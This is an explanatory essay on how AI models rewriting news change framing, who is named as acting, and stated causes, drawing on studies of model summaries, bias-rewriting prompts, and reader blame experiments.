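A writer who summarizes an article in one sentence has to decide what matters most. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, some written by people and others by 27 language models. Nobody asked the models to adopt or avoid a frame. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each summary was framed to portray a specific view.

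By this measure, models without special training framed the news more often than people did in all six subject areas. Both framed political news most often. In their summaries, people framed health and science news least often.

Small, older models such as T5 and BART often framed less than people did, while large general-purpose models, including the GPT, Llama and Claude families, framed more. Framing rates were roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower for models trained on the BBC summaries than for models that were not. As with GPT-4o mini and the Wikipedia sentences, models seem to have picked up some of an organization's habits from examples of what it publishes.

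The exact size of the gap between models and people is open to doubt. One of Pastorino and Moosavi's examples is a story about basking sharks off Scotland. In the human summary, scientists say that tagging the sharks has given "valuable insights" into their behavior. GPT-3's summary mentions only that "several sharks" were tagged over three summers. Pastorino and Moosavi treat the human version as unframed and GPT-3's as framed, because they think GPT-3's presents tagging as potentially dangerous for the sharks. Nothing in GPT-3's sentence seems to suggest danger, and "valuable" is a more obvious judgment than anything in it. GPT-3 did change the salience by leaving out what the scientists had learned, but that is a different fault from the one Pastorino and Moosavi name.

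Length may also explain part of the gap. The texts the jury judged to be framed averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for the rest, and a longer text has more room for interpretation. The models are also old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the rates don't carry over to the models of late 2026. The study is more useful as evidence that a model's summary contains choices of emphasis even when nobody asks for them.

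### Crime stories under three prompts

The project by Kuo and colleagues shows what happens when a prompt does ask for changes in emphasis. They collected crime stories published from 2013 to 2023 by CNN, Fox News, Newsweek, The Daily Beast and The Washington Times. They chose these five outlets to span the American political spectrum. The stories came to 552,883 paragraphs.

Six models scored the paragraphs for bias, and five human annotators checked each paragraph in a sample. GPT-4o mini's scores matched the majority of the annotators 92.5 percent of the time, so it was also chosen to do the rewriting. That figure overstates the agreement, because two raters who both give most paragraphs a zero will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

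The scoring instructions covered bias against racial and religious groups and told the models to ignore any bias unrelated to race, so a paragraph that smeared a mayor or a trade union could score zero for bias.

GPT-4o mini then rewrote the biased paragraphs under three prompts. All required it to keep the core events, relevant context and verified facts, but gave it increasing freedom over the rest.

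| Prompt | What the model changes | Example of permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The reporter's own biased wording | None given |
| Middle | Also biased quotations and the titles of cited articles, which the model paraphrases | "He shared an article with anti-Muslim content" |
| Strong | Also references to the target group, to biased motives and to racially charged events | "He shared an article containing inflammatory content" |

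The two examples in the table describe the same act. Under the middle prompt, readers learn whom the article attacked but don't see the hostile title. Under the strong prompt, they learn only that some people might find it upsetting. The rule that turns racial slurs into "inappropriate comments" also replaces a specific term with a general one. The model did the same in the bakery story, but here the researchers told it to.

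Kuo and colleagues measured success by counting the paragraphs in which a judge found no bias after the rewrite. The table gives separate percentages for paragraphs that started with extreme bias and with moderate bias.

| Prompt | Extreme bias: human judges | Extreme bias: GPT-4o mini | Moderate bias: human judges | Moderate bias: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 32.1 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 84.4 |
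| Middle | 44.2 | 72.0 | 55.4 | 84.8 |
| Strong | 44.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 90.0 |

For extreme paragraphs, the human figure rises by 12.1 percentage points between the mild prompt and the middle one. A likely reason is that much of the worst language in crime stories comes from the people in them, and the mild prompt covers only the reporter's words. Between the middle prompt and the strong one, the human figure rises by 0.6 points, while GPT-4o mini's figure rises by 14.4.

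Hiding the target group and the motive greatly improved the model's ratings of the paragraphs but made almost no difference to the human judges' ratings. For moderate bias, the human judges found hardly any difference between the three prompts. Kuo and colleagues compared each prompt with the original text rather than with the other prompts, so the 0.6-point difference may be only noise. Either way, the strong prompt removes facts for little improvement in the human ratings.

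Scoring rewritten paragraphs for bias also favors removal. A judge will find no bias in "The individual made inappropriate comments", because the sentence mentions no group it could be biased against, and an empty paragraph would score just as well. But Kuo and colleagues also asked people separately how similar the original and rewritten versions were, and the middle prompt scored best.

Annotators still saw bias in more than half of the extreme paragraphs after the strongest rewrite. The models may have missed some loaded wording. But some of these paragraphs probably described racist acts, and annotators may have scored the act along with the description, which rewording can't fix without hiding the act.

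The same confusion may affect which stories the tool picks out. Among paragraphs about crime in Missouri, the share with biased language rose from 1.6 percent in 2013 to 7.7 percent in 2014, the year of the protests in Ferguson over the death of Michael Brown. In Louisiana it rose from 1.9 percent in 2015 to 5.2 percent in 2016, the year of protests in Baton Rouge. Kuo and colleagues interpret these increases as spikes in biased reporting during unrest.

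Some of the prejudice that the models detected may have been the reporters' own. But reporters covering a protest about racism also quote more racist remarks and write more about race, and the scoring instructions did not tell the models to distinguish a reporter's prejudice from prejudice the reporter describes. The Daily Beast, a left-leaning site, was the most likely of the five outlets to publish paragraphs that the detector labeled biased. That could reflect how it writes or how often it covers racism. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that biased language in an article can come from the subject a publisher chose to cover.

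If that is what happened, the tool makes its heaviest edits to stories that are mainly about race. The strong prompt also calls for abstract references to "highly charged incidents, movements, or figures" with strong racial connotations. A model that followed this closely could describe a Klan rally as a gathering by a controversial group. Readers wouldn't know who was marching, so they would have trouble seeing why the rally raised a question of free speech or public order.

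In coverage of the police confrontation that Fridkin and colleagues studied, the same prompt would weaken the race frame and leave the police brutality and law-and-order frames. The rewritten story would still have a frame, which the person who wrote the prompt would have helped choose.

If a reporter gives a burglary suspect's ethnicity and it has no bearing on the case, cutting it is a good edit, because the detail encourages a stereotype and explains nothing. But if someone attacks a shop because its owners are Muslim, the owners' religion is part of the event. The strong prompt calls for language without references to race, ethnicity or religion "when describing negative actions", and this rule applies equally to the burglary and the attack.

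### Readers who want no biased language at all

Kuo and colleagues say they rewrite quotations because their users are sensitive to biased language from any source. This reason is somewhat persuasive. Someone who often meets racist abuse may not want to meet it again in the morning news, and a filter they choose for themselves doesn't change what other readers see. Many newsrooms already avoid printing slurs for similar reasons. Kuo and colleagues also do not allow the model to put softer words inside quotation marks, which protects the integrity of quotations.

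This reasoning supports the middle prompt much better than the strong one. "A man shouted a racial slur at a Black customer" spares readers the word, but they still learn that somebody used a slur and against whom. Sensitivity to the language is a reason to remove the slur, but the strong prompt also removes the customer's race, the fact that makes the incident racist.

The people who lose that fact may be the ones who would find it most useful. A Muslim reader who installs the tool to avoid abuse may still want to know that someone has attacked a Muslim family's bakery three times this year, especially if the bakery is nearby. After a strong rewrite, this reader would learn only of a broken window and some offensive remarks.

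The tool also doesn't give such readers what they supposedly want. It looks only for racial and religious bias in crime news, so someone who dislikes all biased language would still see most of it, while losing information about racism in particular.

The justification also depends on who receives the text. It fits the browser extension that Kuo and colleagues propose, because each reader decides whether to install it, but not the writing aid they propose for journalists. If a reporter accepts a strong rewrite before publication, everyone gets that version, including people who never asked for a filter and would have wanted the original. Kuo and colleagues also suggest that a tool could mark biased passages and offer alternative framings beside them. That would suit both groups, since nobody would lose the original.

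Even readers who chose the filter can agree only to omissions they know about. GPT-4o mini must accompany each rewritten paragraph with a summary of its changes in fewer than five words and a short explanation of how it preserved the facts. A summary such as "removed racial bias" fits the limit but wouldn't reveal that the original paragraph named the victims' religion. The explanation is no more reliable, because the strong prompt tells the model both to keep all the factual information and to leave some out, and the model must explain how it preserved the facts even though it can't do both.

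## Agency: who is said to have done what to whom

The bakery rewrite changed who acts as well as what is emphasized. In the original headline, "Man shouting anti-Muslim slurs smashes bakery window", a man breaks a window. In the rewrite, "Police arrest man over broken bakery window", the police act, and the window is described only as broken. Readers have to infer that the man broke it, though they probably will.

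Agency attribution is how a text presents who did what to whom, including whether it mentions the actor at all. A model can easily change this by accident while removing bias.

### How a sentence loses its actor

In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) studied how American news describes killings by the police. They ranked sentence structures by how clearly each presents the actor and the act. The first five rows of the table follow their ranking, from clearest to vaguest. The last two rows show structures found in crash reports and AI-written stories.

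| Structure | Example | What happens to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Active voice | A police officer killed a man. | Comes first and does the killing |
| Passive voice | A man was killed by a police officer. | Moves to the end |
| Verb turned into a noun | A man was killed in an officer-involved shooting. | Is present, but in an unclear role |
| Passive without an actor | A man was killed. | Disappears |
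| Verb that needs no actor | A man died. | Disappears, along with the killing |
| Object in place of a person | A car hit a pedestrian. | Gives way to the car |
| Event as the subject | The conversation escalated into an assault. | Gives way to the conversation |

Turning a verb into a noun, which linguists call nominalization, lets a writer mention an event without saying who did what. This saves space, but "officer-involved shooting" can also describe someone shooting an officer. "Died" leaves out more than "was killed", because people also die of illness and old age.

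Avoiding the passive voice would not fix all of this. "A man was killed by a police officer" is passive and leaves nothing out, while the last three examples in the table are all active. In 2021, Los Angeles police officers killed a man and a 14-year-old girl who was in a dressing room behind a wall. The department tweeted that "an OIS occurred", meaning an officer-involved shooting, and that "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall". Both clauses are active, but their subjects are an event and a bullet. In the same tweet, officers are the subject when they contact the suspect and search the dressing room.

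Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared police killings only with killings by civilians in which the story identified a suspect, because reporters can't name an actor whom nobody has identified. About 193,000 American television news stories from 2013 to 2019 met their criteria. They found at least one of the vaguer structures in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings and 28.8 percent of stories about killings by civilians. The gap was wider in the opening sentence, and more than twice as wide when the dead person was not reported to have had a weapon.

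The political leanings of the audience and the station's owners did not explain the gap. But Moreno-Medina and colleagues collected official statements on shootings from six police departments and found that vaguer statements tended to go with vaguer coverage. Reporters may have copied the police wording. If so, the original story may already omit the actor, and a language model that rewrites it faithfully will omit the actor too.

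### Effects on blame

Leaving out the actor would matter little if readers supplied it themselves. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) tested this in *How much for a transitive?* with 236 Stanford students, who read about a Mrs. Smith accidentally starting a fire in a restaurant as she gets up from dinner. In one version, "she toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

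Students who read that Mrs. Smith did these things rated her blame at an average of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 in the other group. The first group thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 in damage, and the second group $689.

In a second experiment, 179 students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs. Smith. The panel's rating had a large effect, but the wording still mattered. Students who read the version with Mrs. Smith as the actor asked her to pay $731 on average, compared with $578 among students who read the other version.

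Fausey and Boroditsky then used an event most people already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. They recruited 589 people online. Some read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice", and others that "part of the bodice tore". The first group assigned him 39 percent of the blame and the second group 30 percent. The effect was about the same among people who also watched a video of the moment.

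Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments in English with a large American sample and confirmed both findings. With Croatian students they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the money, so the size of the effect may depend on the language.

Readers may have good reason to respond to such wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* describes an experiment in which people watched someone cause damage and then described what happened. Those who thought the person had done it on purpose were more likely to use wording like "she toppled the candle". If writers choose their verbs this way, a reader can reasonably take the verb as a hint about intent. A model that changes the verb only to sound calmer removes a hint the reporter meant to give,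 or adds one that nobody meant.

The restaurant and Super Bowl experiments compared "she toppled the candle" with "the candle toppled", so they don't reveal the effect of the passive voice. Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested that separately. In March 2022, they showed 2,402 American adults a five-sentence story about a real police killing, with the names removed. The headline took one of four forms:

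- A police officer killed a 52-year-old man.
- A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer.
- A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting.
- A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting.

For half of the participants, the story also mentioned that the man "was reportedly armed".

The ordinary passive, with the officer at the end of the sentence, made no significant difference to how people judged the officer. But the two "officer-involved" versions lowered the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13 percent, compared with the active version. They also reduced support for a penalty from the police department by 7 percent and for a legal penalty by 8 percent.

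Mentioning the weapon also lowered the share who held the officer morally responsible by 9 points, so on this question the change of grammar had as much effect as an important fact about the case. Mentioning the weapon lowered support for penalties by about a fifth, a much larger effect than the grammar had.

At the end, participants retold the story in their own words. Among those who had read the active version, 92 percent stated outright that an officer had shot or killed the man. The figure was almost the same for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", but 16 percentage points lower for "died in an officer-involved shooting". "Died" therefore left some readers unaware that an officer had killed the man. Readers of "was killed" mostly did understand this, and Moreno-Medina and colleagues think that this wording changes how people respond to what they know.

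This shows that the test of comparing readers' answers to four questions is incomplete, because two groups of readers can agree on who did it and still disagree about how responsible that person is. For stories about harm, the test also needs a question about responsibility.

Participants also tended to reuse the sentence structure they had read. Of those who read the active version, 73 percent used the active voice in their own account, compared with about 38 percent of those who read "died". If a model removes an actor from a widely shared article, people who only hear the story from its readers may also get a version without the actor.

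### The car or the driver

Crash reports often mention a vehicle where they could mention a person. A team led by Kelcie Ralph of Rutgers University analyzed American local news reports of drivers hitting pedestrians and cyclists. According to Streetsblog's *six ways the media is still blaming the victim* (2019), 35 percent of the sentences had no actor. In 81 percent of the rest, the actor was the car rather than the driver.

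Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, tested the effect of such wording on 1,537 people in Germany, using an invented article about a fatal crash. One version, modeled on ordinary German reporting, had the headline "Pedestrian hit by car" and described an accident in which the man fell and "got himself severe injuries", a common construction in German. A second version had the headline "Driver hits pedestrian" and described the impact throwing the man to the ground.

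Participants divided responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and other factors. With ordinary wording, they assigned 43.5 percent to the driver and 48.9 percent to the pedestrian. When the wording made the driver the actor, they assigned 48.1 percent to the driver and 44.4 percent to the pedestrian.

A third version also mentioned that the street had no pedestrian crossings and that drivers there often sped, and it left out the claim that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. The driver's share rose to 54.8 percent and the pedestrian's fell to 33.2 percent. Most of that further change must come from the added and omitted information, since the second version had already made the driver the actor.

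The second version differed from the first in several ways, including "collision" instead of "accident", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of replacing "car" with "driver". The crash was invented, and both articles left it unclear why the man was in the road, so there was no correct division of blame to compare with the answers. The experiment shows that wording moves blame by a few points, but not which wording leads readers closer to the truth.

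### Whether models keep the actor

A model trained on news could learn from it to leave out who performed an action. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) raises this possibility and gives the example of a news summary that ends "He then died in an officer-involved shooting". The sentence is adapted from earlier research on the media, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often models write this way.

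Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) measured this in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* They had three models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, retell 2,000 English-language news articles from seven world regions. Each article became a summary a little over half its original length and a story of about 200 words told by one of twelve assigned narrators, including a victim, a perpetrator, a journalist, a bereaved relative and a neutral observer. The models declined to write 74 of the stories, and Claude accounted for nearly all of these refusals. The researchers released the results as ReTold-2k.

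The two models that had not written a given text then compared it with the original article. They looked for six kinds of distortion and decided whether the narrator's viewpoint justified each one. For instance, a narrator who is a victim may leave out facts they couldn't have known. Under the models' instructions, no viewpoint could justify changing who did what to whom, or what caused what.

Three of the six kinds are accountability distortions, which remove the actor, swap the actor for another, or cut the link between an act and its effect. The table gives the average percentage of texts in which a judge found each kind and considered it unjustified.

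| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses the person or group behind it | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim trade places | The perpetrator appears as the victim | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Causal Fading | A stated cause loses its link to the effect | "Died from the shelling" becomes "there was shelling, and there were deaths" | 2.4 | 16.9 |

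Both judges found an accountability distortion in 6.4 percent of the stories and 0.4 percent of the summaries. Under a looser standard, where one judge's finding is enough, the rates rise to between 23.5 and 40 percent for stories, depending on how grave the events were, and between 6 and 9.5 percent for summaries. But stories had the higher rate with either judge and at every level of gravity, even for articles about trade or sports.

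One of the articles reported that a man in Cagliari, Italy, had persuaded his former partner to come to his home "and then allegedly raped her". GPT-5.4 mini retold it as a neutral observer. In its version, the man invites the woman over to discuss their past relationship, and "as the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The retelling keeps the legal caution of "alleged", but it describes a conversation that led to an assault and no longer says that the man allegedly committed it.

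That sentence has no passive verb. Overall, about 13.5 percent of the verbs in the original articles were passive, compared with 6.5 percent in the stories, so counting passives would have made the stories look clearer than the articles about who did what. Park and colleagues found that such distortions often pass fact checks too.

Neither task was neutral rewriting, since the models were asked to shorten articles in one and take on a character's voice in the other, not to reduce bias. The low rate for summaries suggests that a model will mostly keep the actor if it has to stay close to the text, and a word-level edit stays at least that close. A reframing edit gives the model more freedom, and the prompt that Feroz and Kunst used even invited passive constructions. The experiment on police killings suggests that such a prompt would do little harm if it allowed "was killed by a police officer"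 but forbade the model to leave out the officer.

The summaries may also look better than they are, because the judges counted a missing actor only when the original article said explicitly who acted. If a reporter had already written "officer-involved shooting", a summary that repeated the phrase would have counted as faithful. Length also complicates the comparison. The stories averaged 194 words and the summaries 304, so the stories had less room for detail.

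### Which way the distortions lean

The judges also recorded whether each accountability distortion made the perpetrator look more or less responsible. Of the cases that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4 percent made the perpetrator look less responsible. The share is still about two thirds when stories told by perpetrators are excluded, so those stories don't explain the result.

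Most of what the researchers counted as accountability distortion involved either removing the person behind a harmful act or cutting the link between the act and the harm. Both changes usually make that person look less responsible, so some tilt toward leniency was almost inevitable and does not show that the models sympathize with perpetrators. Inventing an extra crime would make a perpetrator look worse, but the researchers counted that separately, as an invented addition. The 67.4 percent also includes distortions that only one judge found, and the judges often disagreed about such cases.

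The differences between narrators are more informative, because the same definitions applied to all of them. When the narrator was a neutral observer, 35 distortions reduced the perpetrator's responsibility and only 2 increased it. For journalists the figures were 21 and 14, too close to establish a tendency either way. Bereaved relatives were the only narrators for whom distortions clearly increased the perpetrator's responsibility more often than they reduced it (44 to 30).

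The numbers are small, and each article had only one narrator, so some of the differences may come from the articles. Still, the neutral observer is the narrator closest to what people request when they ask a model to make an article neutral. Perhaps the models treat a direct statement that someone did harm as taking sides. If so, asking for neutrality could make a model more likely to leave out who did the harm, and asking for a reporter's account might be safer. Someone would have to test both prompts on the same articles to find out.

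### Rewriting the news to add blame

Researchers have also built models to do the opposite. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) worked on Italian reports of men killing women. They were concerned that such reports often make the victim seem partly responsible, as in "Her love for him became fatal". They cite a 2018 survey of young Italians in which 57 percent of boys and 39 percent of girls thought a woman was at least partly responsible for the violence she had suffered.

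The task was to describe the same facts in a way that increases the perpetrator's perceived responsibility. In one example, "Woman murdered by husband" becomes "Man murders wife". The sentences came from a collection of 2,734 news articles, mostly about confirmed femicides. In earlier work, 240 people had rated 400 of the sentences for how strongly they blamed the killer, and a program trained on those ratings had scored thousands more.

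Minnema and colleagues then trained versions of mBART, a translation model, on sentences that assigned either low or high blame. They also gave some versions a list of facts about the case, such as the names, the weapon and the couple's relationship. They only prompted GPT-3, sometimes with example pairs.

Four people rated the rewrites of 50 sentences for blame and for similarity to the original, each out of 10. The version of mBART given the facts before the sentence scored highest on blame, with 4.5, but only 3.6 on similarity. GPT-3 with its best set of examples scored 3.6 on blame and 8.0 on similarity. These results suggest a trade-off between adding blame and preserving content, but this was only a pilot study, and its few raters all came from the researchers' own circle.

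One sentence was a quotation: "How do you want us to feel, when there have been two deaths?" In fact, a man had stabbed his former partner to death and then killed himself. The version of mBART with the list of facts correctly named the man and the victim and mentioned the knife, but it dropped the quotation. GPT-3 kept the quotation but added that a man had "first" killed his ex-wife "and then his new partner". The second murder never happened, and GPT-3 attributed the claim to a speaker who had not made it.

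GPT-3 is an old model, and current ones may invent less, but a better model would not correct the goal. A program designed to increase blame will score higher if it keeps adding blame after the text is accurate. The goal should be to convey as much responsibility as the evidence supports, which may be more or less than in the original sentence.

### When restoring an actor is a correction

Suppose police find a woman dead at home. At first, "Woman found dead at home" is all anyone knows, and even "someone killed her" would be a guess. If a doctor then establishes that another person stabbed her, "Someone stabbed a woman to death" reports the killing without identifying the killer. An AI rewrite that named her husband as the killer at this point would be making an accusation.

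Once the police name a suspect in a killing, the story has to say both who is accused of it and who is accusing them. "Police suspect her husband of killing her" does both. "Her husband killed her" states the suspicion as fact. "Her husband is under suspicion after a domestic incident" omits the killing and the people who suspect him. GPT-3 made a subtler error with a real headline in which police suspected a dead woman's partner. It called him "the principal suspect", though nothing in the headline suggested a ranking of suspects.

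After a conviction, "Man murdered his wife" states what the court found. Replacing "A relationship ended in tragedy" with that sentence is a correction, even though it puts much more blame on the man. An appeal might require adding that the case is not over, but it wouldn't justify going back to a sentence that leaves out the man and the killing.

In police shootings and car crashes, people often agree on who fired or who was driving but not on whether that person was at fault. If nobody disputes that an officer fired the fatal shot, "A police officer killed a man" is accurate even while the investigation is open, but "murdered" would not be. The active sentence makes the officer look worse than "a man died" does, but it does so by stating a fact that readers need.

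German reporters and police also worry that "Driver hits pedestrian" conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola reply that the phrase describes a collision without implicating the driver, since a driver can also hit someone who has walked onto a highway illegally. They are right about the literal meaning, but readers in their own experiment blamed the driver more when the article used such wording, so in practice it does suggest that the driver was at fault. The ordinary wording has the opposite problem, because it leads readers to blame the dead pedestrian more.

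Either version shifts blame, so the better choice is the one that leaves out less. "Driver hits pedestrian" mentions the driver, and the article can add that nobody has established who was at fault. Some guidelines for crash reporting also recommend mentioning the driver.

A model can apply part of this using only the article. It can keep every actor the article connects to an act, and keep the words that mark an accusation as an accusation. If the headline mentions only an "officer-involved shooting" but a later paragraph establishes that an officer fired the shot, the model can move that fact into the headline. If the actor appears nowhere in the article, the model should leave the gap and point it out to an editor, who can call the police department and ask who fired.

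## Causes and certainty: why it happened and how firmly it is stated

The headline "Man smashes bakery window" includes the actor and the act but not the motive. The man may have been drunk, angry with the owner, or hostile to Muslims. A rewrite that keeps him in the headline still shows who broke the window, but readers can misunderstand why he did it.

Causal framing is how a text presents the reasons for an event. These reasons include motives, such as hatred or greed, and background conditions, such as a street without crossings. In von Schneidemesser and Caviola's crash experiment, readers blamed the pedestrian less when the article described such conditions, although the driver was the actor in both versions.

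### Stories about people and stories about conditions

The best-known experiments on causal framing appear in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar. He compared episodic television news stories, which show a concrete case such as one family living in poverty, with thematic stories, which present general evidence such as a rise in the poverty rate.

For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), Iyengar had people in Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. A viewer might think, for example, that a man lost his job through his own fault but that the government should still help him.

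In the poverty experiments, which Iyengar (1990) described in *Framing responsibility for political issues*, the episodic stories showed a particular person or family in hardship. The thematic stories showed no individual poor person. In Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary, viewers of the thematic stories tended to hold society responsible, pointing to causes such as failed government programs or the state of the economy. Viewers of the episodic stories were more likely to blame the poor.

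Iyengar also found that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised viewers' support for the death penalty and for military intervention, according to *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Commonweal's 1992 review of the book. In a 1996 article, also called *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar concluded that television's reliance on episodic coverage hides the connection between social problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

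These findings are less solid than their fame suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out three weaknesses:

- Iyengar used real television news, so the two kinds of story differed in much more than the presence of an individual. A report about one unemployed Black man might compete with a report that gave no information about who the unemployed were.
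- The results varied a good deal between issues, and some went the other way.
- The evidence that blame then changes people's opinions of policies and leaders was mostly correlational.

Experiments on charitable giving also point in the opposite direction. People read that either "dozens of women" or "Jill" had a rare and untreatable disease, with the wording otherwise unchanged. They favored more aid for Jill.

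Ostfeld and Mutz tried to reconcile the two sets of results with an experiment in which a national sample of white Americans read news stories about immigration that were identical except for whether they identified particular victims. Identifying a victim made readers more supportive of policies that would help, but only when the victim closely resembled them. Stories about a dissimilar victim were less effective than stories with no identified victim. Political views also mattered in Boukes (2022), which found that episodic stories lowered the political responsibility people assigned and thematic stories raised it, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

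A story about one person therefore does not always make readers blame that person. But cutting the person or the background from a story can change whom readers hold responsible, and a model asked only for neutral language has no instruction about whether to keep them.

FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) reprints part of a newspaper story about Reuben Robinson, 22, of Camden, New Jersey, who had seldom seen a doctor. He worked about 35 hours a week at an office supply store, but he and his family weren't eligible for the company's health benefits. FrameWorks, which promotes thematic stories, uses this as an example of an episodic story that makes it hard to see past one family's troubles. Even so, the clause about eligibility gives a cause outside Robinson's control. If a model dropped that clause and shortened the passage to "Robinson, who works in a store, had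 no health insurance", everything left would be true, but some readers would assume that he hadn't bothered to sign up.

The story also mentions that Robinson is Black. The headline was about minorities who could not get insurance, so his race was part of the explanation. A model that removes racial descriptions would probably cut it, which would be right in many stories but not in this one. Ostfeld and Mutz's results suggest that the cut could also change which readers sympathize with him.

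### When a rewrite deletes the motive

Crime news already tends to offer little background. *Prime Suspects* describes the usual script of local television news in the United States, in which a crime is a separate violent event and the suspect is its cause. If such a story explains the crime at all, the explanation is often the suspect's motive.

The strongest of the three prompts that Kuo and colleagues used for crime stories tells the model to "focus on actions and behaviors rather than motivations when those motivations involve bias". A hate crime is an ordinary offense, such as assault or vandalism, that someone commits out of prejudice against a group. A model that follows this instruction leaves out the prejudice, so it cannot report a hate crime as one.

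Suppose a story reads: "A man punched a Sikh bus driver on Tuesday. He told police he wanted foreigners off the buses, and prosecutors charged him with a hate crime." Under the rule, this could become "A man punched a bus driver on Tuesday, and prosecutors charged him with assault." The second version has the same attacker, act and prosecutors but omits the man's stated motive, so readers might guess that the two had argued about a fare. It also misstates the charge.

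The rule covers only motives that involve bias, so an AI following it can still report that a robber wanted money or that a husband was jealous. Someone who read a year of crime news rewritten this way would learn that people attack each other out of greed, jealousy and revenge, but would find no cases of racial hatred. Readers would also miss the connections between stories. A city might respond to a pattern of three attacks on Muslim-owned shops, but the same attacks could look like bad luck if they were reported as unexplained broken windows.

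Caution about motives is reasonable because they are hard to prove and early reports can get them wrong. If a reporter infers racism only from the races of the attacker and the victim, an editor should remove the inference. But the rule applies equally to that guess and to a confession or a jury's verdict. Better wording can show the difference: "police are investigating whether he chose the driver because of his religion", "prosecutors say he did", or "a jury found that he did".

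Kuo and colleagues' measurements don't show a loss of this kind. On a scale from −2 to 2, annotators gave the strong rewrites an average of 0.64 for similarity to the original, about the same as the 0.63 they gave the mild ones. The motive rule could still have seriously harmed a few paragraphs without changing the average much, because many of the paragraphs probably mentioned no prejudiced motive.

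### Separating and joining events

A model can also keep a cause and its effect in the text but drop the link between them, which Park and colleagues call Causal Fading. For example, a retelling might mention both the shelling and the deaths without saying that the shelling caused the deaths. Checking for each fact separately would not catch this omission.

One of their cases involves malware called Retadup. A judge model found that the original article traced a causal chain from Retadup to the creation of cryptocurrency and to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Gemini retold the story in the voice of a victim and made the ransom demand the main harm, without establishing that Retadup had made it possible. A second judge model found a different link missing, between the removal of the virus, which the retelling celebrated, and the police operation that removed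 it. Although both judges noticed a missing causal link, the first rated the change as making the perpetrator look worse, while the second rated it neutral.

Park and colleagues also used a program to count causal connectives such as "because". It found 0.12 per hundred words in the summaries and 0.05 in the stories, which at their average lengths is about one in every three summaries and one in every ten stories. The program relies on fixed patterns and will miss some causal wording, but the low numbers suggest that readers often have to infer causes from verbs, sentence order and which details appear side by side. A model that changes any of these can change the apparent cause without adding or deleting a "because".

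The following versions of an invented story contain the same two events.

| Wording | Link between the events |
|---|---|
| Three patients died because the city closed the clinic. | Stated |
| Three patients died after the city closed the clinic. | Suggested |
| The city closed the clinic in March. Three patients died in April. | Left to the reader |
| Three patients died in April. (The closure appears eight paragraphs later.) | Easy to miss |

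"After" is the most misleading of these. It literally states only the order of events, so a writer can defend it as accurate, but many readers will take it to mean "because". A model could easily introduce it when combining short sentences to improve flow. Splitting long sentences to simplify them could have the opposite effect, making an established cause look like a coincidence.

The right version depends on what investigators know. If a coroner found that the patients died because they couldn't get treatment, the first version is accurate and the other three understate the finding. If nobody has looked into the deaths, the first version makes an accusation, the second hints at it, and even the third invites suspicion by placing the events side by side. In that case, the story should add that the cause of the deaths is unknown. A model can't add that unless the article supports it, but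 it can avoid making the link stronger or weaker than the reporter did.

### One headline in three versions

The MSNBC headline about the Civil Rights Act shows how a rewrite can change the actor, the cause and the level of certainty at once. The table compares the original with the two versions o3-mini produced for Feroz and Kunst.

| Headline | Actor | Cause | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" | Trump attacks a law | His attack frees others to discriminate | Flat assertion |
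| Word-level edit: "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate" | Trump criticizes a law | His criticism somehow gives permission | Flat assertion |
| Reframing edit: "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination" | Trump has a stance, and unnamed people judge it | His stance permits discrimination, in their view | Somebody's opinion |

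The word-level edit preserves the sentence's certainty, because both versions use "is", but it damages the causal claim. An attack on a law can weaken the law and so free employers to break it, whereas criticism gives nobody permission to do anything. Changing "license" to "permission" also loses the suggestion that people will get away with doing wrong, since a permission could be for something harmless. Feroz and Kunst nevertheless describe the edit as fully preserving the sentence's content and the author's judgment.

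The reframing edit goes further by changing the kind of claim. The original was a columnist's opinion piece, so readers who saw the label knew whose judgment it was. "Viewed as" turns the columnist's argument into a report of what other people think. It also suggests that a number of people hold this view, which wasn't in the original headline.

The new teaser under the headline weakens the claim again. "Could permit" makes discrimination sound less likely, and the new stated purpose, simpler hiring rules, makes it sound unintended.

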